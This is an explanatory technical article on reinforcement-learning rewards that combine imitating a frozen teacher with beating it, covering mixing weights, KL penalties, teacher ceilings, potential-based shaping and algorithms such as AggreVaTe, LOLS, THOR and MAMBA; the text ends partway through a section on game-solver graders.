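# Rewarding a student for imitating a fixed teacher and for beating it: how the two terms shape reinforcement learning

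## The reward, its two terms and the weight between them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete attempt. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

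A program that already does the task tolerably well, such as a game solver or a larger language model, can help by serving as a teacher. It stays frozen while the new policy, the student, learns. The teacher scores the student's steps before the final outcome is known, and these scores are called intermediate evaluations. The student's reward then has two terms. The imitation term rewards the student for acting as the teacher would, and the competition term rewards it for getting a better result than the teacher. The mixing weight λ sets the share of each term.

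The two terms agree when the teacher's action is the best one available and conflict when it isn't, which is also the only case where the student can do better than the teacher. If λ is too large, the total reward in those cases is higher for copying the teacher's mistake than for taking a better action. The λ at which this happens depends heavily on the exact form of each term.

### Why early feedback helps

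Task rewards are often sparse, meaning that nearly every step earns nothing. For a language model, the reward is usually zero for every token (a word or piece of a word) until the last one, which receives a score for the whole answer (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning beyond Teacher*). Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to an arithmetic question. Training makes that attempt less likely, but the reward doesn't show whether the model got the order of operations wrong or made a calculation error.

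Lu compares ways of training a student to ways of learning chess. A novice who plays without a coach gets only one piece of feedback per game, whether they won or lost. Watching a grandmaster shows the novice excellent moves, but in positions the novice will seldom reach. It is better to have a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves, from "blunder" to "brilliant".

A student that learns only from the teacher's games can make a small mistake, reach a state the teacher never visited, and have no training for what comes next. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, restate a result from the 2011 work on the DAgger algorithm that if the student errs at a rate ε on the teacher's states, the worst-case cost can grow as εT² over an episode of T steps. Asking the teacher for advice in the states the student visits improves on this, provided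 the teacher knows how to recover from the student's mistakes, which not every teacher does.

### The formula and its names

The combined reward is

r = λ·I + (1 − λ)·C

where I is the imitation term and C the competition term. At λ = 1 only imitation counts, at λ = 0 only competition.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used almost exactly this formula to train a simulated robot arm to stack blocks and pour. Its I came from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the student's behaviour from human demonstrations. Its C was the task's own reward, which changed only when the arm passed from one stage to the next (reaching, lifting, stacking). With the two terms in balance, the arm solved tasks that neither term could solve alone and earned higher returns than the human demonstrations. Unlike the full design, this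 setup has no fixed teacher, because the discriminator keeps learning alongside the student, and its task reward doesn't compare the student with anyone.

The design has no settled name. Zhu and colleagues call theirs a "hybrid reward", and *InfoGAIL* (2017) uses "reward augmentation" for adding other incentives to an imitation objective. In *TGRL*, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) call the imitation term "teacher-student learning" and the weight a "balancing coefficient". Song and Zheng group such methods for language models under "joint objectives". The teacher is variously called an expert, a demonstrator, a reference policy or an anchor. The symbol λ doesn't always multiply the same term either. In *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs*, Li, Li and Liu (2025) multiply the reward by λ, so a large λ means little imitation. Yang and colleagues also attach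 λ to the reward. A reader who carries a value of λ from one paper to another can easily get the balance backwards.

### What the imitation term can be

The simplest version of the reward is a match bonus. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Apprentice*, trained an agent to play nine browser games from screenshots, with a hand-written program for each game as the teacher. The program reads the game's internal state and can supply a good action at any moment. The student's candidate action gets 1 if it has the same effect on keyboard and mouse as the program's action, 0 if not, and −0.5 if it is malformed or uses a control that the game forbids. The reward has no term for beating the teacher, so an action better than the program's gets 0, like any other mismatch.

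A match bonus works only when the student chooses from a short list of actions. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) points out that with continuous actions, such as joint velocities or steering angles, random exploration will hardly ever hit the expert's exact action, and every other action counts as equally bad. The paper instead uses a reward that stays high for actions close to the expert's.

A log-probability reward is graded from the start. It equals log π_T(a), the logarithm of the probability that the teacher's policy π_T gives to the student's action a. The reward is about −0.01 for an action the teacher would take 99 times in 100, and about −4.6 for one it would take once in 100. Shenfeld and colleagues use this form, averaged over the student's actions.

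The KL penalty, the commonest form for language models, adds one correction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the student's π from the teacher's:

KL(π‖π_T) = Σ π(a)·[log π(a) − log π_T(a)]

The extra term, log π(a), changes the optimum. With the log-probability reward alone, the student does best by always taking the teacher's most likely action, whereas with the KL penalty it does best by reproducing the teacher's whole probability distribution. On-policy distillation uses this penalty alone. The student writes its own attempts, the teacher gives its probabilities for each step, and training reduces the divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above.

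### What the competition term can be

A step score compares each action with what the teacher would have achieved from the same state. A difference in return is the student's total minus the teacher's, given only at the end. A win reward is 1 if the student beats the teacher and 0 otherwise, whatever the margin.

If the student and teacher play separate episodes, the student can't affect the teacher's return. Subtracting that return therefore lowers the value of every student strategy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. A plain task reward like that of Zhu and colleagues thus has the same best policy as a reward for the student's margin over a fixed teacher. The subtraction can still help a person interpret the scores, since zero now means the student matched the teacher. A win bonus creates a different incentive because it rewards narrow and large wins equally.

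For language models, a win usually means that a judge prefers the student's answer. One such objective, from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), is the probability that an answer beats one from a fixed opponent policy, minus a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The opponent and the reference can be different models, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses their effects separately. The best policy generally depends on the opponent. But Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that if a single score per answer explains all the judge's preferences (the Bradley–Terry assumption), the same policy is best against every opponent.

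### A worked example with a match bonus

Suppose the teacher's strategy scores 6 on a task and a better strategy scores 10. Dividing the difference by 10 gives a scaled gain of Δ = 0.4. Suppose also that the term C adds this gain to the reward once, at the end, and the imitation term I adds 1 for every step at which the student's action matches the teacher's. The better strategy differs from the teacher's at k steps.

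Over an episode of T steps, a student that copies the teacher throughout collects λT and no competition reward. A student that follows the better strategy collects λ(T − k) + (1 − λ)Δ. The better strategy comes out ahead when (1 − λ)Δ is larger than λk, which rearranges to

λ < Δ/(k + Δ)

For k = 1 the limit is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29. For k = 5 it is 0.07, and for k = 20 it is 0.02.

The imitation term therefore penalizes the student for the number of steps that differ from the teacher's, regardless of how much those steps gain. At λ = 0.25, the student can still learn a strategy that earns 10 through one surprising move. But it won't learn a strategy that earns the same 10 by playing slightly differently throughout, even with more training, because copying the teacher gives a higher total reward.

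These limits hold only for the units of the example, so a reported mixing weight means very little without the scale of both terms. If I is the fraction of matching steps instead of their number, five departures in a 20-step episode lower I by 0.25 instead of 5, and the limit rises from 0.07 to 0.62. If I remains a count but C is a win bonus, so that Δ is 1, the limits become 0.50 for one departure and 0.17 for five, but a strategy that earns 6.1 now gets the same bonus as the one that earns 10.

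*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for weighting this kind of sum. Its method, TIGER, rewards a robot for following a trajectory that an imitation policy proposes, and it sets the weights so that the most imitation reward a failed attempt can collect is less than the reward for finishing the task. A failed attempt can therefore never earn more than a successful one. This condition is weaker than the inequality above, because between two successful attempts, the one closer to the proposed trajectory can still earn more.

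TIGER also rewards the robot for the change in a tracking measure from one step to the next, to discourage it from stalling at a pose that already scores well. This resembles an older technique, potential-based reward shaping, which gives every state a score and rewards the student for moving to states with higher scores. Over an episode, the gains and losses cancel, except for a part that depends on where the episode starts and ends. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recommends this technique when expert knowledge is imperfect, because it preserves the ranking of policies by value. A match bonus can change that ranking, as it does in the example, because it is given for actions and does not cancel over the episode.

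The weight on the match bonus can also vary from step to step. Zhou and colleagues estimate how critical each state is by simulation: they run the opposite of the program's action for n steps in a row, hand control back to the program, and check whether the game survives. The fewer such mistakes a state tolerates, the more weight its match bonus gets. The full method completed 57.8% of episodes. With equal weights it completed 40.6%, less than the 43.3% the agent had reached before this phase of training. However, criticality only reflects how much a departure can hurt. Neither scheme gives credit for a departure that would improve on the program's play, and when the weights vary, such a departure forgoes a larger bonus at a critical step.

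### The same choice under a KL penalty

Replace the match bonus with a KL penalty and reduce the task to one step. The student now maximises (1 − λ) times its expected C, minus λ times KL(π‖π_T). Dividing by 1 − λ leaves

expected C − β·KL(π‖π_T), with β = λ/(1 − λ)

and, going the other way, λ = β/(1 + β). Equal weights, λ = 0.5, correspond to β = 1.

The best policy has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Set the derivative with respect to each probability π(a) to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is log π(a) = log π_T(a) + C(a)/β + a constant, and therefore

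π(a) ∝ π_T(a)·exp(C(a)/β)

The optimal student starts from the teacher's probabilities and shifts them towards actions with a high C, more strongly as β shrinks. This optimum is unique when the set of actions is finite (*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2026). The formula is much older than its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, traces its use in control theory in the 2000s, and says the language-model literature "largely rediscovered these results independently".

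In this example, the teacher takes its own action with probability 0.99 and the better action with probability 0.01. The better action again has a gain of 0.4.

| λ | β | Best choice with a match bonus (k = 1) | Probability of the better action with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | teacher's action | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | teacher's action | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | better action | 4.8% |
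| 0.10 | 0.11 | better action | 27% |
| 0.08 | 0.09 | better action | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | better action | 95% |

The match bonus produces a switch at 0.29. The KL penalty produces a slope, and the better action draws level with the teacher's only at a λ of about 0.08. (A log-probability reward without the correction would put a switch at that same 0.08.)

The KL penalty for an action depends on how unlikely the action is under the teacher. If the teacher had given the better action a probability of 0.1, that action would become as likely as the teacher's own at a λ of 0.15. At a probability of one in a million, λ would have to be 0.03. With a match bonus, the student loses the same amount for taking the teacher's second choice as for taking an action the teacher would never take. The KL penalties also add up over an episode. If the better strategy needs five departures, each with a probability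 of 0.01, it becomes as likely as the teacher's own only at a λ of about 0.02.

The KL penalty is infinite for an action to which the teacher gives probability zero. Zero times any exponential is still zero, so the student never takes that action, however much it would gain. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) similarly observes that as β goes to 0, the procedure becomes ordinary optimisation, but only over actions to which the reference policy gives a probability above zero. This is a problem with teachers that always name one move, such as game solvers, because a strict KL penalty then rules out every other move. Shenfeld and colleagues clipped their log-probability term because it could also become infinite. A clipped penalty behaves rather like a match bonus, since the penalty per step has a fixed maximum. Swapping the two policies in the divergence gives KL(π_T‖π), which penalises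 the student for neglecting what the teacher does and leaves some room for actions that the teacher never takes.

The policy described so far is the one perfect training would reach, and actual training can stop well short of it. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters to win against a frozen copy of its starting version, with a KL penalty towards that same copy, at values of β from 1 down to 0.001. In theory, a smaller β should allow a higher win rate. On one dataset, lowering β from 1 to 0.01 raised the win rate from 43% to 70% when the reward was the probability of winning, but reduced it from 67% to 46% when the reward was the logarithm of that probability. Across all their runs, the training loss predicted the win rate far better than β did.

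### The teacher ceiling

An imitation term that stays in force can keep the student's performance near the teacher's, an effect called the teacher ceiling. At λ = 1, the ceiling follows from the formula because the best policy is a copy of the teacher. *InfoGAIL* (2017) described it as a limit on imitation learning in general, with the student's potential "bounded by the capabilities of the expert". With mixed rewards, the ceiling varies in strength and depends on timing. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) warns that supervision withdrawn too late can pull the student towards a suboptimal teacher.

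Yang and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter language model that averaged 15.4% on four mathematics competitions. They trained a copy of it with reinforcement learning until it reached 46.0%, then used that copy as the teacher for the original. On-policy distillation raised the original's score to 46.5%. On programming tasks, the teacher scored 61.2% and the distilled student scored 60.8%.

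The same paper also trained a student to outperform its teacher without any new task reward. Matching the teacher is equivalent to maximizing a reward of log π_T − log π_0 with an equally weighted penalty for moving away from the original model, π_0. The reward measures how much the teacher has raised the log-probability of each token above the original model's. Increasing the reward's weight to 1.25 moves the student further than the teacher in the same direction. At that weight, the student reached 48.0% in mathematics and 62.1% in programming, a point or two above its teacher. In the notation used here, this corresponds to λ = 0.8 with the log-ratio as C, so four-fifths of the weight was still on imitation. At a reward weight of 1.5, results got worse and training could become unstable.

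Some plateaus have other causes. When Yang and colleagues used a much larger teacher that averaged 59.7%, the 4-billion-parameter student stopped at 42.6% and a smaller one at 23.1%, both far below the teacher's level. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) finds that the student itself sets a limit. After distillation, its accuracy on a single attempt always stayed below what it had reached before distillation with the best of many attempts, and the gain came from problems it could already sometimes solve. A stronger teacher doesn't always help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), weaker teachers gave quick progress and then an early plateau, but the strongest teacher was the least effective. Lowering λ is an obvious remedy only when a student stalls level with its teacher, and a student that stalls below its teacher needs a different one.

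### A starting point or a target

The KL-penalised objective is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to maximise a reward learned from people's judgements, with a penalty that keeps it near a frozen reference model, usually its own starting version. Li and colleagues show that this objective is mathematically the same as the one used with a teacher, but that the penalty serves a different purpose. In learning from human feedback it keeps the model from drifting away from the reference, while with a teacher it pulls the student towards an expert.

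The effect of a larger penalty weight λ depends on where the student starts. If the student starts as a copy of its reference, the divergence is initially zero and a larger λ makes the student change less, until at λ = 1 it learns nothing. A student with a stronger teacher starts far from that teacher, and a larger λ makes it move faster and further towards the teacher.

The case for relaxing the penalty also differs between a target and an anchor. Li and colleagues suggest starting with imitation and steadily raising the weight of the reward during training, though they had not yet tested this schedule. It makes sense for a target, which becomes less useful as the student catches up with the teacher. But an anchor protects against errors in the reward, and those tend to matter more the harder the student optimizes for it.

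One frozen model can also be both the opponent the student is rewarded for beating and the reference it is penalized for moving away from. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, the starting model was both, so the penalty pulled the student back towards the model it had to beat.

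## Scoring each step by what the teacher would achieve from there

The teacher's expected future result gives a finer measure of a step than a match bonus does. The teacher value V_T(s) is the total reward to expect from state s if the teacher acted from there to the end. When the student takes a step from s, earns a reward r and arrives in s′, the score of that step is

r + V_T(s′) − V_T(s)

Each score assumes that the teacher takes every later step. A step scores above zero if it is better than the teacher's average step from that state, and below zero if it is worse. The teacher's own steps therefore score zero on average.

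Four algorithms build on this idea: AggreVaTe (2014), LOLS (2015), THOR (2018) and MAMBA (2020). Each uses a fixed teacher and intermediate evaluations. The score is a competition term, and none of the four has a separate imitation term or a mixing weight in the sense used so far. They differ in how much they rely on the teacher's expected results to judge future steps. If the student considers only the score of its next step, it judges everything after that step by what the teacher would achieve. Counting every score up to the end of the episode amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the teacher's values only help the student learn faster.

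### How the scores add up

In an episode of three steps, from s₀ to the final state s₃, the scores add up to

(r₀ + V_T(s₁) − V_T(s₀)) + (r₁ + V_T(s₂) − V_T(s₁)) + (r₂ + V_T(s₃) − V_T(s₂))

V_T(s₁) and V_T(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. V_T(s₃) is zero, because no reward is left to earn after the end. What remains is

r₀ + r₁ + r₂ − V_T(s₀)

which is the student's return minus the return the teacher would expect from the same start. The same cancellation, known as telescoping, works for an episode of any length. A student that beats the teacher by four points has therefore collected step scores that total four, and the separate scores show where it gained and lost them. If the task involves chance, single scores also contain luck, which averages out over many episodes.

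Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the averaged version, now called the performance difference lemma. They used discounted rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The score is then r + γV_T(s′) − V_T(s), and the same terms cancel. *CAST* (2026) applies the lemma to the values of game solvers to train language models.

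The values cancel even when the estimate of V_T is badly wrong, so the scores still add up to the student's return minus a constant. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020), which introduced MAMBA, states the lemma for any function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode. Errors in the estimate cause harm when the student acts on only some of the scores.

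The lemma also shows why it is safe to improve on a teacher one step at a time. Since the teacher's own choice scores zero on average, every state has at least one action with a score of zero or more. A student that always takes the action with the highest expected score has a total score of at least zero, and so does at least as well as the teacher. This guarantee requires exact values and a student that can carry out the chosen actions.

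### When the best policy stays the same

The teacher's contribution to the score is V_T(s′) − V_T(s), a difference between two states, so it is a case of potential-based shaping, which the previous section contrasted with a match bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding the difference of any potential Φ between successive states leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task. They traced some well-known bugs in reward design to added rewards that lack this form. For example, a bonus for each step towards a goal, with no matching deduction for steps away from it, lets an agent keep collecting reward by walking back and forth.

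The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break in practice. With discounting, the added term must be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potential must have the same value however the episode ends. If an estimate gives 3 to one losing position and 0 to another, the student earns three extra points for losing in the first way. The potential can depend on the state but not on the action. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the teacher's log-probability for each action, or its estimate of the action's value, removes the guarantee.

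Kwon and colleagues instead compute a state value from a teacher language model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. The value is high when many good continuations are available. They add the change in this value to a student's training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This improved results across several benchmarks and student sizes. The students had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the teachers had 7 or 8 billion.

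The guarantee also concerns the best policy over the whole episode. It does not cover a student that maximises only the next score.

### Why one step ahead is not enough

Suppose a task starts with a choice between left and right, and gives its reward at the end. After going left, the teacher gets 6. After going right, it would get only 2, although a move it wouldn't make there leads to 10. The teacher goes left, so V_T at the start is 6.

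| Path | First score | Second score | Total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the teacher's move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Right, then the teacher's move | −4 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Right, then the better move | −4 | +8 | +4 | 10 |

A student that looks one step ahead compares 0 with −4 and goes left, passing up a path that would beat the teacher by 4, because the loss comes first. More training doesn't help, because even if the student reaches the right-hand state by accident and learns the better move there, going right still scores −4. V_T measures what the teacher would achieve from that state, and the teacher hasn't changed.

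AggreVaTe has this limitation. Ross and Bagnell (2014) designed it in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* to fix a different problem. DAgger treats all disagreements with an expert as equally bad. In their example of a car near a cliff, the expert just steers straight once the car has gone over the edge, so a student that drives off immediately can easily match the expert from then on. Scoring by teacher values would give the turn that sent the car over the edge a very low score.

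In each AggreVaTe training episode, the student acts up to a random step and tries an action there, and the teacher then finishes the episode. The result is one sample of what the teacher would achieve after that action. The student collects these samples over many rounds and trains to choose the action with the best expected result. Ross and Bagnell prove that in the long run, the student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most the number of steps times an average error per step. This error is the gap between what the teacher would achieve after the best action and after the action chosen by the best policy the student can represent.

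That error can be large when the teacher is much more skilled than the student. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road without trouble. No policy available to the student can stay on it, although some could manage the long road. The teacher's values are higher for the short road, so the student takes it and falls off a cliff. The teacher's value here is too high for what the student can do, whereas in the left/right example it was too low.

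*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) finds a related problem in on-policy distillation. Even when a teacher earns more than the student over whole episodes, a small update towards the teacher can lower the student's reward, because the student can't yet follow up the teacher's actions as the teacher would. The paper's method weights each teacher action by its advantage under the student's own values, which is how much better that action is than the student's average action.

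### Letting the student finish some of the attempts

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, changed who completes the episode. Their algorithm, LOLS, was built for language tasks such as finding the grammatical structure of a sentence, where a program makes a series of linked decisions. At each decision the student has reached, LOLS tries every available action. With probability p the teacher completes the attempt, and otherwise the student does. (The paper calls this probability β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.)

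In the left/right example, going left is worth 6 whoever finishes. If the student already knows the better move, going right is worth 2 when the teacher finishes and 10 when the student does, which averages 10 − 8p. Going right is therefore better when p is below 0.5. The two choices tie at 0.5, the value Chang and colleagues used in their experiments.

If the student doesn't know the better move, going right is worth 2 whether the teacher or the student finishes, so mixing the two doesn't help. LOLS also trains only on decisions the student reaches by its own play, so a student that always goes left never practices the decisions on the right. In Chang and colleagues' version of the example, the states after the two choices look identical to the student, so whatever it learns after one choice carries over to the other.

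Their guarantee combines two quantities. One is the student's shortfall against the teacher, which is negative if the student is ahead. The other is the sum, over all steps, of what the student could gain by changing its decision at that step alone. LOLS keeps

p × (shortfall against the teacher) + (1 − p) × (total gain available from single changes)

below an error term. If that error were zero and p were 0.5, the gains still available could not exceed the student's lead over the teacher. A student level with its teacher would have no single change left that helped, and a student with a lead of 4 might still be missing improvements worth up to 4.

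But the error doesn't always go to zero, even with unlimited training and a student that can represent any policy. In the left/right example, the best choice is left if the teacher finishes, which earns 6, and right if the student finishes, which earns 10. At p = 0.5, choosing separately for each case would average 8, but the student has to make one choice for both and gets 6, which leaves an error of 2.

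A policy is locally optimal if no change to a single decision can improve it, but it can still be poor. For example, a student that goes left, and would make the teacher's move if it went right, earns a return of 6. It is locally optimal because it would have to change both decisions at once to earn 10. Chang and colleagues also prove that, for any method that changes one decision at a time, the number of updates needed to reach even a local optimum can grow as 2 to the power of the episode length.

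In practice, LOLS did well. The table shows the percentage of words in *Wall Street Journal* sentences that a parser attached to the correct parent word. In all nine cases, the student's own decisions led up to the tested action.

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Mixed, p = 0.5 | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad (arbitrary legal actions) | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

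Mixing made almost no difference with an optimal teacher, but with a bad one it gained 13.6 points over relying on the teacher alone. But when the same team trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with an optimal teacher, mixing reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 94.1%.

Later work on language models dropped the mixture. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) trains with the teacher's continuations for a set number of rounds and then switches to the student's own, on the grounds that interleaving the two causes theoretical problems.

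### Counting more than one score

Another remedy is to keep the teacher's values unchanged and add up the scores from several steps before judging an action. In the left/right example, two steps are enough, because going right and then making the better move totals +4, while going left totals 0.

This is the principle of THOR, which Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, present as a bridge between imitation and reinforcement learning. The student maximises the sum of the next k scores. After cancellation, and without discounting, that sum is

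r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k + V_T(s_{k+1}) − V_T(s₁)

The objective counts the student's next k real rewards and uses the teacher's value in place of later ones. This is AggreVaTe's objective when k = 1, and plain reinforcement learning with a shaped reward when k has no limit.

How large k has to be depends on how close the teacher's values are to optimal. If they are the values of an optimal policy, the best action in every state scores zero and all worse actions score less, so one step is enough. For values that differ from the optimal ones by ε, Sun and colleagues construct a task in which the one-step student loses an amount proportional to εγ/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. They also prove that a k-step student loses at most an amount proportional to εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is 99 for one step, 9.5 for ten steps and 1.5 for fifty.

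Here ε measures the distance from the optimal values. A weak teacher therefore has a large ε even if the student knows the teacher's values exactly. A longer horizon compensates for both a weak teacher and bad estimates.

The proof assumes that one policy can maximise the k-step sum from every state at once, which can fail. Suppose there is one extra step before the left/right choice and k = 2. Going right is best from the choice itself, but going left is best from the step before, because the two-step window then ends right after the choice. No single policy can therefore maximise the sum from both states. The practical version of THOR avoids this conflict by maximising an average over the states the student visits, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

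Sun and colleagues tested THOR on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum or making a one-legged robot hop. They trained a teacher, recorded its attempts and fitted a value function to the recordings. The student could use this value function, which was a rough estimate, but not the teacher itself. On the four tasks with continuous actions, k had to be about 20% to 30% of the episode length for good results, and the one-step student learned very little. On a harder version of Acrobot, a swing-up task, with episodes of 200 steps and a reward only for success, THOR with k at 50 or 100 clearly outperformed reinforcement learning without a teacher.

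One-step learning did have a good average result on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Setting k to the whole episode, so that all the scores count, still worked better than the same learning algorithm without the teacher's values. Shaping helps even when the look-ahead is long enough to cancel out every error in those values. A shorter k helps by reducing noise, because the student doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward.

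### Several weak teachers

MAMBA replaces the sharp cut-off at k steps with a gradual one. It values an action at its own score plus w times the next score, w² times the one after, and so on. Cheng and colleagues call this weight λ, but it is different from the mixing weight and has roughly the opposite effect. At w = 0 the student looks one step ahead and depends most on the teacher, and at w = 1 it does plain reinforcement learning. For a student that has learned the better move, going right in the example is worth −4 + 8w, so it becomes the better choice once w is above 0.5. At w = 0.9 it is worth +3.2.

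The method can also use several teachers at once. An appendix to *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* gives an example with two teachers, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Each earns 1/2. A student can earn 3/4 by switching from one to the other at the right moment, and 1 by switching twice. A student that tests the teachers separately and copies the better one earns only 1/2, because the teachers tie.

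MAMBA therefore uses the highest of the teachers' values in each state:

f(s) = the largest of V¹(s), V²(s), …

The step score is then r + f(s′) − f(s). The scores still add up correctly even though f generally isn't the value of any one teacher, because the lemma holds for any function that is zero at the end. If the values are exact, a student that picks the action with the highest expected score does at least as well as the best teacher from every state, by the same reasoning as with one teacher.

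Training alternates between two kinds of episode. In the first, the student acts until a random step, then a randomly chosen teacher finishes the episode, providing data to estimate that teacher's values. In the second, the student acts alone to the end and updates its policy from the weighted scores. Training doesn't require knowing which actions the teachers took.

Cheng and colleagues used partly trained networks as teachers on four simulated control tasks. In CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best teacher scored 87 and the worst 9. With the best teacher alone and w = 0, the student improved faster than one trained without a teacher and scored well above the teacher, but it didn't reach the best possible performance. It scored higher with w = 0.9. The intermediate setting of 0.5 did worse than either, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it combined the drawbacks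 of both.

With w = 0.9, MAMBA did much better than both one-step learning and plain reinforcement learning on all four tasks, even with a single teacher. The comparison was less fair on the task with a four-legged walker, where every method got the same number of episodes per round instead of the same number of steps. Cheng and colleagues blame this for the poor result of plain reinforcement learning on that task.

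Adding teachers that were strictly worse than the first could improve the results further. The best number of teachers was eight for CartPole, four for a double pendulum, and two for each of the walking robots. Each teacher needs its own value estimate, and all teachers share the same budget of episodes, so on harder tasks the estimates became less accurate as the number of teachers grew.

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticises MAMBA for needing a lot of data and being unreliable with poor teachers. It adds the student itself to the set of teachers. In the left/right example, once the student has learned the better move, its own value of 10 for the right-hand state replaces the teacher's 2. Going right then has a positive score even for a student that looks only one step ahead. However, the standard of comparison now changes as the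 student improves, so the score no longer measures the margin over a fixed teacher.

### Where the teacher values come from

All of these guarantees depend on accurate teacher values in the states the student visits. One way to estimate these values is to let the teacher play on from each such state. The estimates are right on average but noisy, and the teacher must be able to take over at any moment. Cheng and colleagues calculate that, with a single handover at a random step of each episode, the variance of the student's updates is larger than in ordinary reinforcement learning by a factor equal to the episode length.

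The alternative is to train a network to predict the values. Its errors are more systematic, and even small ones can mislead a one-step student. In the task that Sun and colleagues constructed, good states carry no penalty and bad ones carry a penalty of 1 per step. The estimated future penalty is slightly above 0.5 in the good states and slightly below 0.5 in the bad ones. Each estimate is off by only a little more than 0.5, but their order is reversed, so the student moves to a bad state and incurs the penalty at every step, forever.

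Kakade and Langford show that, in general, a student that acts greedily on estimates of a policy's values, with a maximum error of ε, can perform worse than that policy by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, with values scaled as an average reward per step, an error of 0.1% of the reward range can lower performance by almost 20% of that range. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which trains a model to write computer-checked proofs, treats shaping with true values only as an ideal because they are unknown.

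Value estimates are usually worst in states that the teacher rarely visits. Sun and colleagues fitted their values to recordings of the teacher's attempts, which covered only a small part of the possible states on the more complex robots. MAMBA lets the student act for a while, then collects value data by having the teacher take over, so the data come from states the student reaches and shift with its behaviour. The teacher still has to act usefully, though. Cheng and colleagues note that their teachers can be weak but not completely random, since a random teacher's values give hardly any guidance on which states are better.

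## Game solvers and trained networks as move-by-move graders

Many of a student's moves can score above zero against a weak teacher's values. None can if the teacher is a game solver or a strong network that always plays its highest-rated move, because the teacher's own move gets the top score and every other move gets the same or less. The student therefore maximises this score by copying the teacher, even though the score looks like a competition term because it compares the two.

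Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this case. *StepScorer* (Xu, 2026) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft and penalised it for actions that a frozen network rated poorly. *CAST* used solvers to score a language model's moves in three puzzle games. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on chess puzzles, using a chess network's predicted win probability as the reward. The match bonus that Zhou and colleagues used in browser games is an imitation term by design, so it is a useful comparison.

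| Experiment | Frozen teacher | Reward for one move | Can a move earn more than the teacher's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Network from an earlier training run | Minus the regret | No |
| *CAST* | A solver for each game | Fall in the number of moves left to win | Only in Minesweeper |
| Hwang and colleagues | Chess network | Win probability after the move | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hand-written program for each game | 1 for a match, 0 for another valid action, −0.5 for an invalid one | No |

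The spacecraft and puzzle-game experiments add the teacher's grade to the task's own reward, which requires choosing how much weight to give each. The chess models and the browser-game agent learn only from the teacher's grades, apart from small rewards and penalties for the form of the answer.

### A penalty with no refund

Xu's teacher comes from a training run of 500,000 steps and stays frozen while the student learns. It supplies Q_T(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The regret of an action is the gap between the teacher's highest rating in that state and its rating of the action taken:

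regret(s, a) = max Q_T(s, ·) − Q_T(s, a)

The student receives r − α·regret, where r is the game's own reward and α is 1.

Suppose the teacher rates the lander's four options (no engine, left, main, right) at 120, 115, 90 and 40. Each option's regret is the highest rating minus its own, so the regrets are 0, 5, 30 and 80. The student loses 5 points for firing the left engine even if that would lead to a better landing. Regret is never negative, so no action can earn more from this term than the teacher's favourite.

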